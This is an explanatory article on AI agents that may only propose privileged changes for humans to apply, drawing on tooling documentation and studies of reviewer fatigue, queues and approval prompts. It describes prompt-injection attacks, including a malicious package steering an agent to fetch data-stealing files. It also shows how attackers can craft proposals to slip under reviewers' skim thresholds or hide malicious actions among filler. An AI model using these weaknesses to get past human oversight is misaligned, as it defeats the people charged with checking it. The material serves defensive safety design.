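# AI Agents That Propose Changes Only Humans Can Apply: How Well the Safeguard Works

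## How the pattern works and what it guarantees

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, such as reading files, running searches or calling other software. Some organisations let agents do all of this but don't let them make privileged changes, which are actions that need special rights, such as altering a production database, merging code or granting access. The agent may only write a proposal, which contains a draft of the change and any explanation the agent gives for it. A person with the necessary rights then applies the change or declines to. This is called the propose-then-apply pattern. The reviewer is the person who decides on a proposal, whether or not they also apply it.

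### From fault to fix

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop times out every evening. The shop's engineers give an agent read-only access to the logs, the performance measurements and the text files that describe the company's servers. The agent finds that the database runs out of memory at busy hours. It drafts a one-line edit that would move the database to a larger machine, writes a paragraph explaining the change, and does nothing further.

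The company manages its servers with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that compares such text files with what is actually running and works out how to make the two match. An engineer takes the agent's draft and has Terraform compute a plan, which lists the operations the edit would cause. The plan is worth reading because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Some one-line edits make Terraform destroy a database and build an empty one in its place, and an engineer couldn't learn that from a fluent paragraph about memory limits.

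After the engineer reads and approves a plan, somebody may edit the files before Terraform runs, and a fresh run could then make changes nobody has reviewed. A saved plan prevents this by tying the approval to an exact set of changes. The engineer saves the plan to a file and later gives Terraform that file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file already contains the final results of all planning decisions, and the engineer cannot add further planning options. HashiCorp's introduction to planning notes that Terraform then makes only the changes in the plan, even if planning and applying happen on different machines at different times.

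Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, because supplying the file counts as approval. A separate command displays the plan, but the engineer doesn't have to run it. Binding approval to a saved plan therefore guarantees that whatever runs is what the reviewer could have read, but not that the reviewer read it.

The engineer applies the plan with their own credentials (the keys or tokens that prove a right to make changes), and the system keeps a record. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists what the record should contain: the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer. The gap between the two times also gives an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading.

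### What the software enforces and what it leaves to the reviewer

The agent in the example has no credential that could alter the database, so it cannot make the change alone, however badly it errs. This matters most against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, to divert it from what its user wants. No known way of instructing a model reliably prevents this, but without the credential the agent still cannot make the change alone, even if the injection succeeds.

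GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing shared code, builds on this reasoning in its agentic workflows, automated jobs that include an AI agent. The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use. The agent therefore runs in an isolated container with no secrets. Even the token for calling the language model is kept in a separate program. GitHub states that, as a result, even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository, where the project's code is stored.

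That guarantee covers only what the agent does directly. An agent that can read files and reach the internet can leak a password without changing anything, so GitHub also puts a firewall around it. A hijacked agent can overwhelm the project's maintainers with pointless proposals, so the workflow's author can limit how many it makes. A proposal can also have effects before anyone approves it. Proposals on GitHub are usually pull requests, which are changes to a shared code base that take effect only when someone with permission merges them. But many projects run automatic jobs on each pull request before it is merged, and those jobs may have privileges of their own. By default, GitHub holds back these jobs for its Copilot coding agent until a person clicks a button. Administrators can remove the hold, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access or reach the project's secrets.

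The remaining route runs through the reviewer, and here the software guarantees nothing about quality. Two quantities describe the situation. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are in fact faulty or harmful. The catch rate is the share of those faulty proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects. With N proposals, base rate b and catch rate c, the number of bad changes that go through is

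N × b × (1 − c).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer stops 7 of the faulty ones and approves everything else. The catch rate is 70%, and three faulty changes go live. The approval rate, the share of all proposals the reviewer accepts, is 99.3%. A reviewer who refuses 7 proposals at random has the same approval rate, but an average catch rate below 1%. So a high approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish a careful reviewer of a good agent from one who is rubber-stamping, that is, approving without an assessment that could have led to refusal. Distinguishing them requires the catch rate, and calculating that requires knowing which proposals were faulty.

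Two tendencies could lower the catch rate. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person faces many approval requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and it can occur even on the first request. Both are most harmful with silent defects, which trigger no error message or failed test and which only inspection can find. A reviewer who looks at proposals one at a time may also miss a harm that arises only from several harmless-looking steps combined.

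### Permission prompts, later review and automated checks

Most agents that "ask first" work differently. They request permission for an action and, if the user agrees, carry it out themselves. GitHub's *Application card* describes how its command-line agent asks before it modifies files or runs potentially dangerous commands, and how users can switch the questions off with a single option. Changing a setting is enough to remove the human check because the agent already has the power to act, whereas an agent without the credential can't apply changes until someone gives it one.

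*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 had run-time approval of individual operations, 16 had configured limits on what the agent can reach, and 14 had user-written policies. A drawback of run-time approval, the paper notes, is that one coding task can set off dozens of prompts. Usage records show that users approve such prompts at very high rates. Much of the evidence about human review concerns these prompts rather than the propose-then-apply pattern itself. Both involve a person's decision, but under the pattern even a user who has stopped paying attention still has to carry out the change.

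Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, comes close to this pattern, but it can apply a change itself once a human grants permission. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that at the lower permission level, the agent has read-only access and must ask when it needs to act. In an example Microsoft gives, if the user clicks "Grant permissions", the agent reruns its failed command with the user's credentials.

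The same Microsoft product also has an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and then reports what it did. Reviewing changes after the fact can limit damage when they are easy to reverse, but it does little about a deleted database or an email that has already been delivered.

Finally, an automated check is a program or second AI model that judges a proposed action before or instead of a human. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count an AI reviewer's approval toward the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. New commits cancel the AI's approval, so it covers only the exact content reviewed, much like a saved Terraform plan. With the option on, a project that requires one approval could meet that requirement without a human reviewer,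 though merging remains a separate step.

### Current systems

Coding agents that can only produce pull requests come closest to the worked example. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push only to a single branch (a side copy of the code), never to the main one. It signs its commits, names the person who set the task as co-author and links each commit to a session log. Under Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the merge is left to the user. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who set the task does not count, and another reviewer must approve the change.

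GitHub's agentic workflows separate the agent from the credential more strictly, but they don't always involve a person. The agent records the changes it wants in a structured file. After it finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the file and makes the changes that the workflow's author has allowed. For code, that job applies the agent's edits to a new branch and opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. By default, it refuses edits to sensitive files, such as dependency lists or the agent's own instruction files. It also caps a proposal at 100 files and one megabyte. A megabyte is about 20,000 lines at fifty characters a line, so the cap will stop a runaway agent but won't keep proposals short enough for a person to read. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that a workflow's author can also configure the separate job to publish content or, experimentally,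 to merge pull requests automatically, in which case no human approves the change even though the agent still holds no credential.

Return of control, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service for building agents, has the same gap. Normally, a Bedrock agent sends its chosen action straight to a program that executes it. With return of control, the agent sends the action's name and parameters to the customer's own application, which might show the request to a person or might just run it. In the example in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, the code looks up the weather in Seattle without human review. AWS closed this generation of the product to new customers as of July 30, 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*.

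Apache Magpie, a framework for agents that help open-source maintainers, has the strictest written rule. Its *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) requires explicit confirmation for every change that outsiders can see, even a label on a bug report. Maintainers cannot give standing approvals, and a countdown that applies the change unless somebody cancels it does not count as consent. The maintainer must see the final text as it will appear, not a summary of what the agent plans to post. An exception, off by default, allows automatic merging for trivial classes of change such as formatting. It can be turned on only after at least two release cycles of manual confirmation and an evaluation of how contributors are faring.

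Even so, Magpie is partly a permission-prompt system in the sense used here. The maintainer personally sends emails and opens new pull requests. For most other changes, the framework passes write tokens to the agent's process, which applies the change once the maintainer has confirmed it. The safeguard for those changes depends on the confirmation step working, because the agent's process has the credentials to make them.

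| System | Who carries out the change | Must a person agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Terraform plan, run by an engineer | The engineer | Yes |
| Copilot cloud agent | Whoever merges the pull request | Yes, though an AI approval may count toward required reviews |
| GitHub agentic workflows | A separate job; for code, usually a person who merges | Depends on configuration |
| Bedrock return of control | The customer's application | Depends on the application |
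| Apache Magpie | The maintainer for emails and new pull requests, otherwise the agent's process | Yes, outside the optional exception |
| Azure SRE Agent, review mode | The agent | Yes |
| Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode | The agent | No |

Magpie and the AWS guidance differ on how much a human should review. Magpie requires confirmation of each change. It gives the example of an agent that sorts 200 pull requests in ten minutes, and argues that without confirmations the maintainer has handed their authority to a program. Confirming each one at that pace would leave the maintainer three seconds per request. Magpie even lets the maintainer confirm all the changes with one key, provided every item has appeared on the screen. The AWS guidance warns that sending every action to a human leads people to approve actions without checking them, so it reserves review for riskier operations. It recommends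 sorting actions by fixed rules, because text that can mislead the agent could also cause a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. Both documents describe what the software should do, and neither measures how many faults reviewers catch.

Products can also move along the range. AWS's DevOps Agent began close to the worked example. AWS describes it as finding the root cause of an incident and drafting a plan with steps to fix the problem, validate the result and undo the change if necessary. Takayama (2026), who had followed a series of read-only updates to the agent, reported in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that it received its first write permissions on August 25, 2026. In a newer description, AWS calls it AWS Ops Agent and says it acts on customers' infrastructure.

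### Older roots

Splitting a dangerous power between two holders is an idea much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper also formulates least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. Both ideas are still current. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes least privilege and human oversight in its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

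David Clark and David Wilson applied a bookkeeping practice to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In a well-run firm, the person who orders goods doesn't also authorise the payment. Their version for computers, separation of duties, bars anyone who creates or certifies a procedure for changing data from running it. GitHub follows the same logic when it refuses to count approval from the person who set the agent's task. The engineer in the worked example is separate from the agent but reviews and applies changes alone, with no second human to check their work.

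Requiring two parties to make a change protects against a single deception only if they judge independently. Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion defeats their separation-of-duty rule, but the protection can also fail without collusion. A reviewer who knows the problem only from the agent's account is not very independent, and may approve a bad change simply because they believe that account.

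Writers on advanced AI encountered the same difficulty. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which works out the best action as an agent would but, instead of executing it, displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. A map program similarly suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a stricter version, an "oracle AI" that affects the world only by answering questions. They judged it probably safer than an unrestricted system but still dangerous, partly because a capable enough system might use its answers to get people to do what it cannot do itself.

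## What theory predicts about human review

Simple models show some of the limits reviewers face even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Most of these models describe settings similar to the propose-then-apply pattern, such as workers checking AI drafts or users answering permission prompts. Their predictions about time and attention also hold here, because withholding the agent's credentials doesn't give the reviewer more of either.

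### Harm and the approval rate

If a fraction b of N proposals is harmful and the reviewer catches a fraction c of the harmful ones, the reviewer lets N × b × (1 − c) harmful changes through. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and the reviewer also refuses 20 harmless ones by mistake.

| Catch rate | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmful proposals that get through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
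| 100% | 10 | 0 | 97.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 97.5% |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 98.0% |

The reviewer in the top row approves none of the harmful proposals and the one in the bottom row approves all of them, yet their approval rates differ by only one percentage point. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 proposals at random has the same approval rate as the one in the top row, 97.0%, but on average approves 9.7 of the 10 harmful proposals.

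The algebra shows why. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch harmful proposals when those proposals are rare. If 1% of proposals are harmful, even going from catching none to catching all of them would change the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a small change in how often reviewers reject harmless proposals could hide that. Researchers therefore measure the two rates separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, scores each model on the share of errors it correctly rejects (the hit rate) and the share of correct recommendations it wrongly rejects (the false-alarm rate). The paper explains these measures with the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations.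 From the two rates, it calculates how well the overseer tells good recommendations from bad ones and how readily it rejects recommendations in general. Both measures are needed because a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more often, without getting any better at spotting them.

The number of faults that reviewers catch doesn't show how well review works either. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect (N × b × c), while the damage comes from the errors they miss (N × b × (1 − c)). Three caught faults could mean that three existed and the reviewer found them all, or that ten existed and seven were applied. If reviewers start to skim, they catch fewer faults, which looks like an improvement in the agent.

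The formula also assumes that the catch rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so halving the base rate halves the harm. That assumption may not hold for human reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the average miss rate was 51.1%. If reviewers of proposals share this tendency, a better agent will make fewer harmful proposals but reviewers will stop a smaller fraction of them, so the harm will fall by less than the formula predicts.

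Majority voting made results worse in that condition, because when the average person is wrong more often than right, a majority is wrong even more often. In code review, however, a single refusal can usually block a change. Three reviewers who each miss 51.1% of faults would all miss the same fault about 13% of the time if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the prevalence effect pushes all reviewers toward the same mistake. Even so, adding reviewers helps more when any one of them can block a change than when the majority decides.

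### Capacity and queues

The catch rate depends on review time, which runs out quickly. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and each proposal needs 6 minutes of careful reading. The reviewer can read 60 proposals a day. If twenty agents make 15 proposals each, there are 300 to review, which leaves 1.2 minutes for each. Naito writes the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the review time each one needs, and C is the time available. In this example, V × L is 1,800 minutes and C is 360.

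When only humans can apply changes, unread proposals stay unapplied, so the harm stays low but the backlog grows by 240 proposals a day. An organisation that won't accept the backlog has to run fewer agents, find more reviewers or spend less time reading each proposal.

The effect of shorter reading times depends on how the chance of finding a fault grows with time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden targets. The chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. If κ is 3 minutes (again an illustrative figure), a reviewer catches 86% of faults in six minutes of reading and 33% in 1.2 minutes. Suppose 3 of the 300 daily proposals are harmful. Skimming all of them lets 2.0 harmful proposals through per day on average. Reading 60 at random with care and approving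 the other 240 unread is worse, at about 2.5, because the first minute spent on a proposal is more likely to reveal a fault than the sixth. But if a quick rule could put all three harmful proposals among the 60, careful reading would let through only 0.4. The capacity argument assumes that careful reading takes six minutes and that the reviewer can't tell in advance which proposals need it. Better displays or reliable sorting would therefore weaken the argument considerably.

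Delays set in well before the reviewer runs out of minutes. In the simplest queueing model, proposals arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary around an average τ according to an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones). If ρ is the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work fills, the average time from a proposal's arrival to the decision is

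τ / (1 − ρ).

When τ is 6 minutes, the average time is 12 minutes at a 50% load (30 proposals a day) and 60 minutes at a 90% load (54 proposals a day). At a 100% load, the average time grows without limit because there is no spare time to catch up after a slow review.

The one-hour wait at 90% load assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply a more general formula in which the wait also grows as review times become more variable. If every proposal took exactly six minutes to review, the wait would fall to 33 minutes. If the variance of review times were four times what the exponential model assumes, it would rise to 141 minutes. The assumption that proposals arrive at random is also optimistic, because twenty agents responding to the same outage will deliver their proposals together, and bursts lengthen the wait. However,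 these figures are long-run averages, and a team that clears its queue every evening may never reach them.

A long queue also changes how a sensible person reviews. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when delaying the rest of the queue does more harm, and lower when missed errors do more harm or the reviewer is more skilled. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and add to the congestion, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Even an attentive reviewer then passes drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without reading them properly.

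That result assumes that delays hurt reviewers, that reviewers may skip reading, and that errors occur by chance. An attacker who learns the threshold can write proposals that look just safe enough to fall below it, so reviewers may catch a far smaller share of attacks than of accidental errors. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding random inspections, which an attacker cannot predict.

Hiring more reviewers gives limited relief if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and notes that it can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure. Naito's argument concerns institutions where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices and courts, and open-source projects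 are similar. A company that runs its own agents, however, can cap the number of proposals they make, which stops the volume from growing once it reaches the cap.

### Fatigue and the best number of requests

If each request also tires the reviewer, sending the reviewer more actions can lower safety. For example, an agent might attempt 200 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A filter sends the riskiest actions to a human and lets the rest go ahead. The numbers in this table are invented.

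| Requests sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95% | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 60 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |

Raising the number of requests from 20 to 60 shows four more harmful actions to a reviewer who is still fairly alert. Raising it to 200 adds only one more, and the reviewer, now tired, misses most of the other nine as well. Adding requests helps as long as it increases the number of harmful actions the reviewer sees by a larger percentage than it reduces the catch rate. Fatigue alone doesn't guarantee that an intermediate number of requests is best. If the catch rate in the last row were 75%, the reviewer would stop 7.5 harmful actions, and asking about everything would be best.

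Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, ran a simulation of this kind on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. A guard combining fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the guard escalated the others to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first C requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how many dangerous actions got through.

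With C at 25, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, whereas escalating everything let through 57%. With C at 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let through 22%, whereas escalating everything let through 39%. The paper also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless filler actions. When the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 filler actions give the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 filler actions, after which the reviewer tires in this case too.

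Turan states that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and that nobody fitted the curve to real people. The exact percentages also mean little because Turan chose hard cases. The labels make 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, counting those that merely warranted approval, and a realistic stream would contain a far smaller share of dangerous actions. The labels are also open to dispute. Three AI personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately, with the cautious one calling 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. This affects the harm formula too, because its base rate and catch rate have no definite values until people agree on what counts as harmful.

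The optimal number of requests depends on how the reviewer tires. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dividing image-classification tasks between a person and an AI. The simulated person in that paper warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% early in the session and then falls toward 50%. It resets between sessions, which represents a night's rest. With such a curve, a reviewer who received only a few requests would not have warmed up yet. The optimum would also apply to each session, so breaks or a second shift would raise the daily number. Experiments are needed to measure how fast real reviewers tire.

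Applying this model to the propose-then-apply pattern needs care, because Turan's guard lets the agent carry out whatever it doesn't escalate. Under the pattern, every privileged change reaches a person, so the organisation sits at the full-escalation end of the curve. It can move away from that end by giving the agent credentials for some kinds of change, but this removes the guarantee for those changes. It can also do so by having the agent make fewer proposals, which keeps the guarantee intact but makes the agent less useful.

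### When to ask

An organisation can also change the number of requests by changing how much work each one covers. An agent might submit a ten-step job as one proposal or stop for review between steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this choice as a problem of minimising time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as travel booking and image editing, and saw a recurring sequence. The person confirms whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they look through the steps to diagnose the error, correct the agent, and wait while it redoes the work from that step on.

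The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = A + P₀ × B(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D + F + R + B(m − 1)].

A is the time it takes to confirm the result at step j. P₀ is the probability that all the steps since i are correct, and B(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error might have occurred, and Pₘ is the probability that it occurred there. If it did, the user takes time D to diagnose the error and F to correct it, the agent takes time R to redo steps m to j, and the process resumes from the last correct step. Because there is always a check at the end, a program can start there and work backwards, choosing the best next check for every position.

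The paper gives a five-step example in which every unit of confirming, diagnosing and redoing takes the same time, and the steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best times to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after almost every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeed 99% of the time.

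Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a final check in each. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the gain came from early errors, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. With late errors, supervision with checkpoints took 4.5% longer than with a single final check.

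The model makes four assumptions: outputs are clearly right or wrong, users don't know the task well and so inspect the steps in order, errors spread to later steps, and a verified step is correct. The last assumption is the most doubtful for safety. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and a user who misses a silent defect at one checkpoint has approved it from then on. The main study provides little evidence about vigilance, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and people look for errors when they expect them.

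The model also counts only time, so it treats a wrongly deleted file as no worse than the seconds needed to redo the step. This assumption fits agents that only propose changes better than the agents the model describes, which act as they go. While an agent is only drafting, a wrong step wastes only time, so the model is a reasonable guide to when a person should look at unfinished work, but not to whether someone should check the change before it is applied. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

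### The cost of checking and the cost of doing

Review saves effort only if checking a proposal takes less work than making the change unaided. Bartolucci and Vivo state the condition as

review time + (probability of a missed error × average time to repair it) < time to do the task by hand.

In one illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error the reviewer misses, and repairing one takes about 2.3 hours on average. Using the AI therefore takes an average of 0.85 hours per task. If 25% of drafts contained such an error, the average would be almost 1.1 hours, longer than doing the task by hand. Even at 15%, the occasional long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them, so tasks wait longer with the AI than without it unless the manual workload already fills at least about 76% of the team's time.

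How much time a reviewer saves by checking the agent's work instead of redoing it depends on what has to be checked. In the example of the failing checkout page, the engineer can quickly see from a saved Terraform plan that the edit will enlarge the database and do nothing else. To be sure that a shortage of memory caused the timeouts, however, the engineer might have to repeat most of the agent's investigation. An engineer who checks only the plan saves a great deal of time but takes the diagnosis on trust.

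Lijo calculates how long a reviewer should check a draft to minimize total time, including later repairs. Suppose a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time only when more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are faulty. If 10% are faulty, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of faults. If 1% are faulty, the best time is under a minute, which catches 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts have faults that the reviewer misses.

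So an agent that errs a tenth as often makes the work faster but not safer, until its error rate drops below the threshold. If the time saved goes into more proposals, more faults get through in total. Whether safety stays exactly constant depends on the assumed search curve, but more generally, the reviewer's own choices link b and c in the harm formula, even without fatigue or a prevalence effect. Fewer faults escape when the reviewer has more at stake or faults are easier to find, because either change lowers the threshold.

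The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the agent's error rate. A reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed faults are counted, provided the true rate is above 8.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is below the 0.85% threshold would require auditing 352 drafts and finding no faults. Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. But it switched between checking everything and checking almost nothing, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change.

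*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) predicts such jumps in people too. In its model, a worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it unchecked, and a slight difference in checking skill can change which option the worker chooses. The worker weighs their own effort against their own share of the loss from a failure. The employer usually loses more, so an employee can rationally skip checks even when this leaves the employer worse off than before it had the AI. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time but fully matched the experts' findings in 39.5% of cases, down from 44.7% alone. One clinician is weak evidence, but this trade of accuracy for time fits the model. It would disappear if the reviewer bore the full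 loss from a missed fault. The propose-then-apply pattern goes partway towards that, because the engineer applies the change with their own credentials and the record carries their name.

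## Experiments on repeated approval requests

The catch rate of Turan's simulated reviewer never falls below 20%, however tired the reviewer gets. In an experiment published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, real people started with a catch rate below 20%. The experiment tested permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than the propose-then-apply pattern. The researchers knew which requests were dangerous, so they could measure the catch rate directly.

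### The test with 1,053 people

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, on the same commands.

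The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check caught alone. The testers refused 5.2% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked. If the testers and the check had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, not 6, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

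Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, which would account for the smaller part of the failure, because testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If it came at a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be those who clicked through quickly, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

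Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the testers in this experiment refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then refusing 17% of dangerous ones shows some ability to tell the two apart, while refusing 5% shows hardly any.

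### How far the figures carry over

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they probably refused fewer dangerous commands than developers protecting their own database would. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which 57 people saw a browser's security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. In another study the paper reviews, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

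Other features of the design may instead have raised the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual, and every session contained a dangerous command, which is probably far more often than a developer meets one at work. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for real projects. The gap between people and the check is more reliable, at least for commands like these. A personal stake would have to raise people's catch rate more than sixfold to close it, whereas in the bank study 64% of those using their own passwords heeded the warning, compared with 47% overall.

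Planting one command per person gives a good estimate of the average catch rate, but not of how catch rates differ between people. Perhaps about one tester in seven reads every prompt and catches nearly everything, or perhaps everyone reads prompts occasionally. The difference matters to an organisation choosing its reviewers, because in the first case it could pick the careful ones.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. The article doesn't list the planted commands. Anthropic built auto mode to block irreversible and destructive actions, so a test of clearly dangerous commands suits it well. In a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps won't keep them safe, but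 points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. In his example, a malicious software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person reading the same command would probably approve it too. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

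The combined figure of 89.6% is even less likely than the separate ones to hold in other settings. The testers answered every prompt, with no check to filter them first. A reviewer who saw only the commands the check allowed would have far fewer requests to read, and might be more alert or might assume that the check had already caught anything dangerous. If reviewers caught 17% of the 116 commands the check allowed, the total would rise to 90.9%, and if they caught half, to 94.5%. Reviewers may also know things that aren't in a command's text, such as that a database named "test" holds live customer records.

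Human reviewers can also add more when the automated check is weaker. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of those misses would raise the total share caught by 11 percentage points.

### Habituation to warnings

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, begins quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that when people saw security warnings in a brain scanner, activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further with later ones. But a drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people make worse decisions, and most early studies of warnings put many exposures into one laboratory session.

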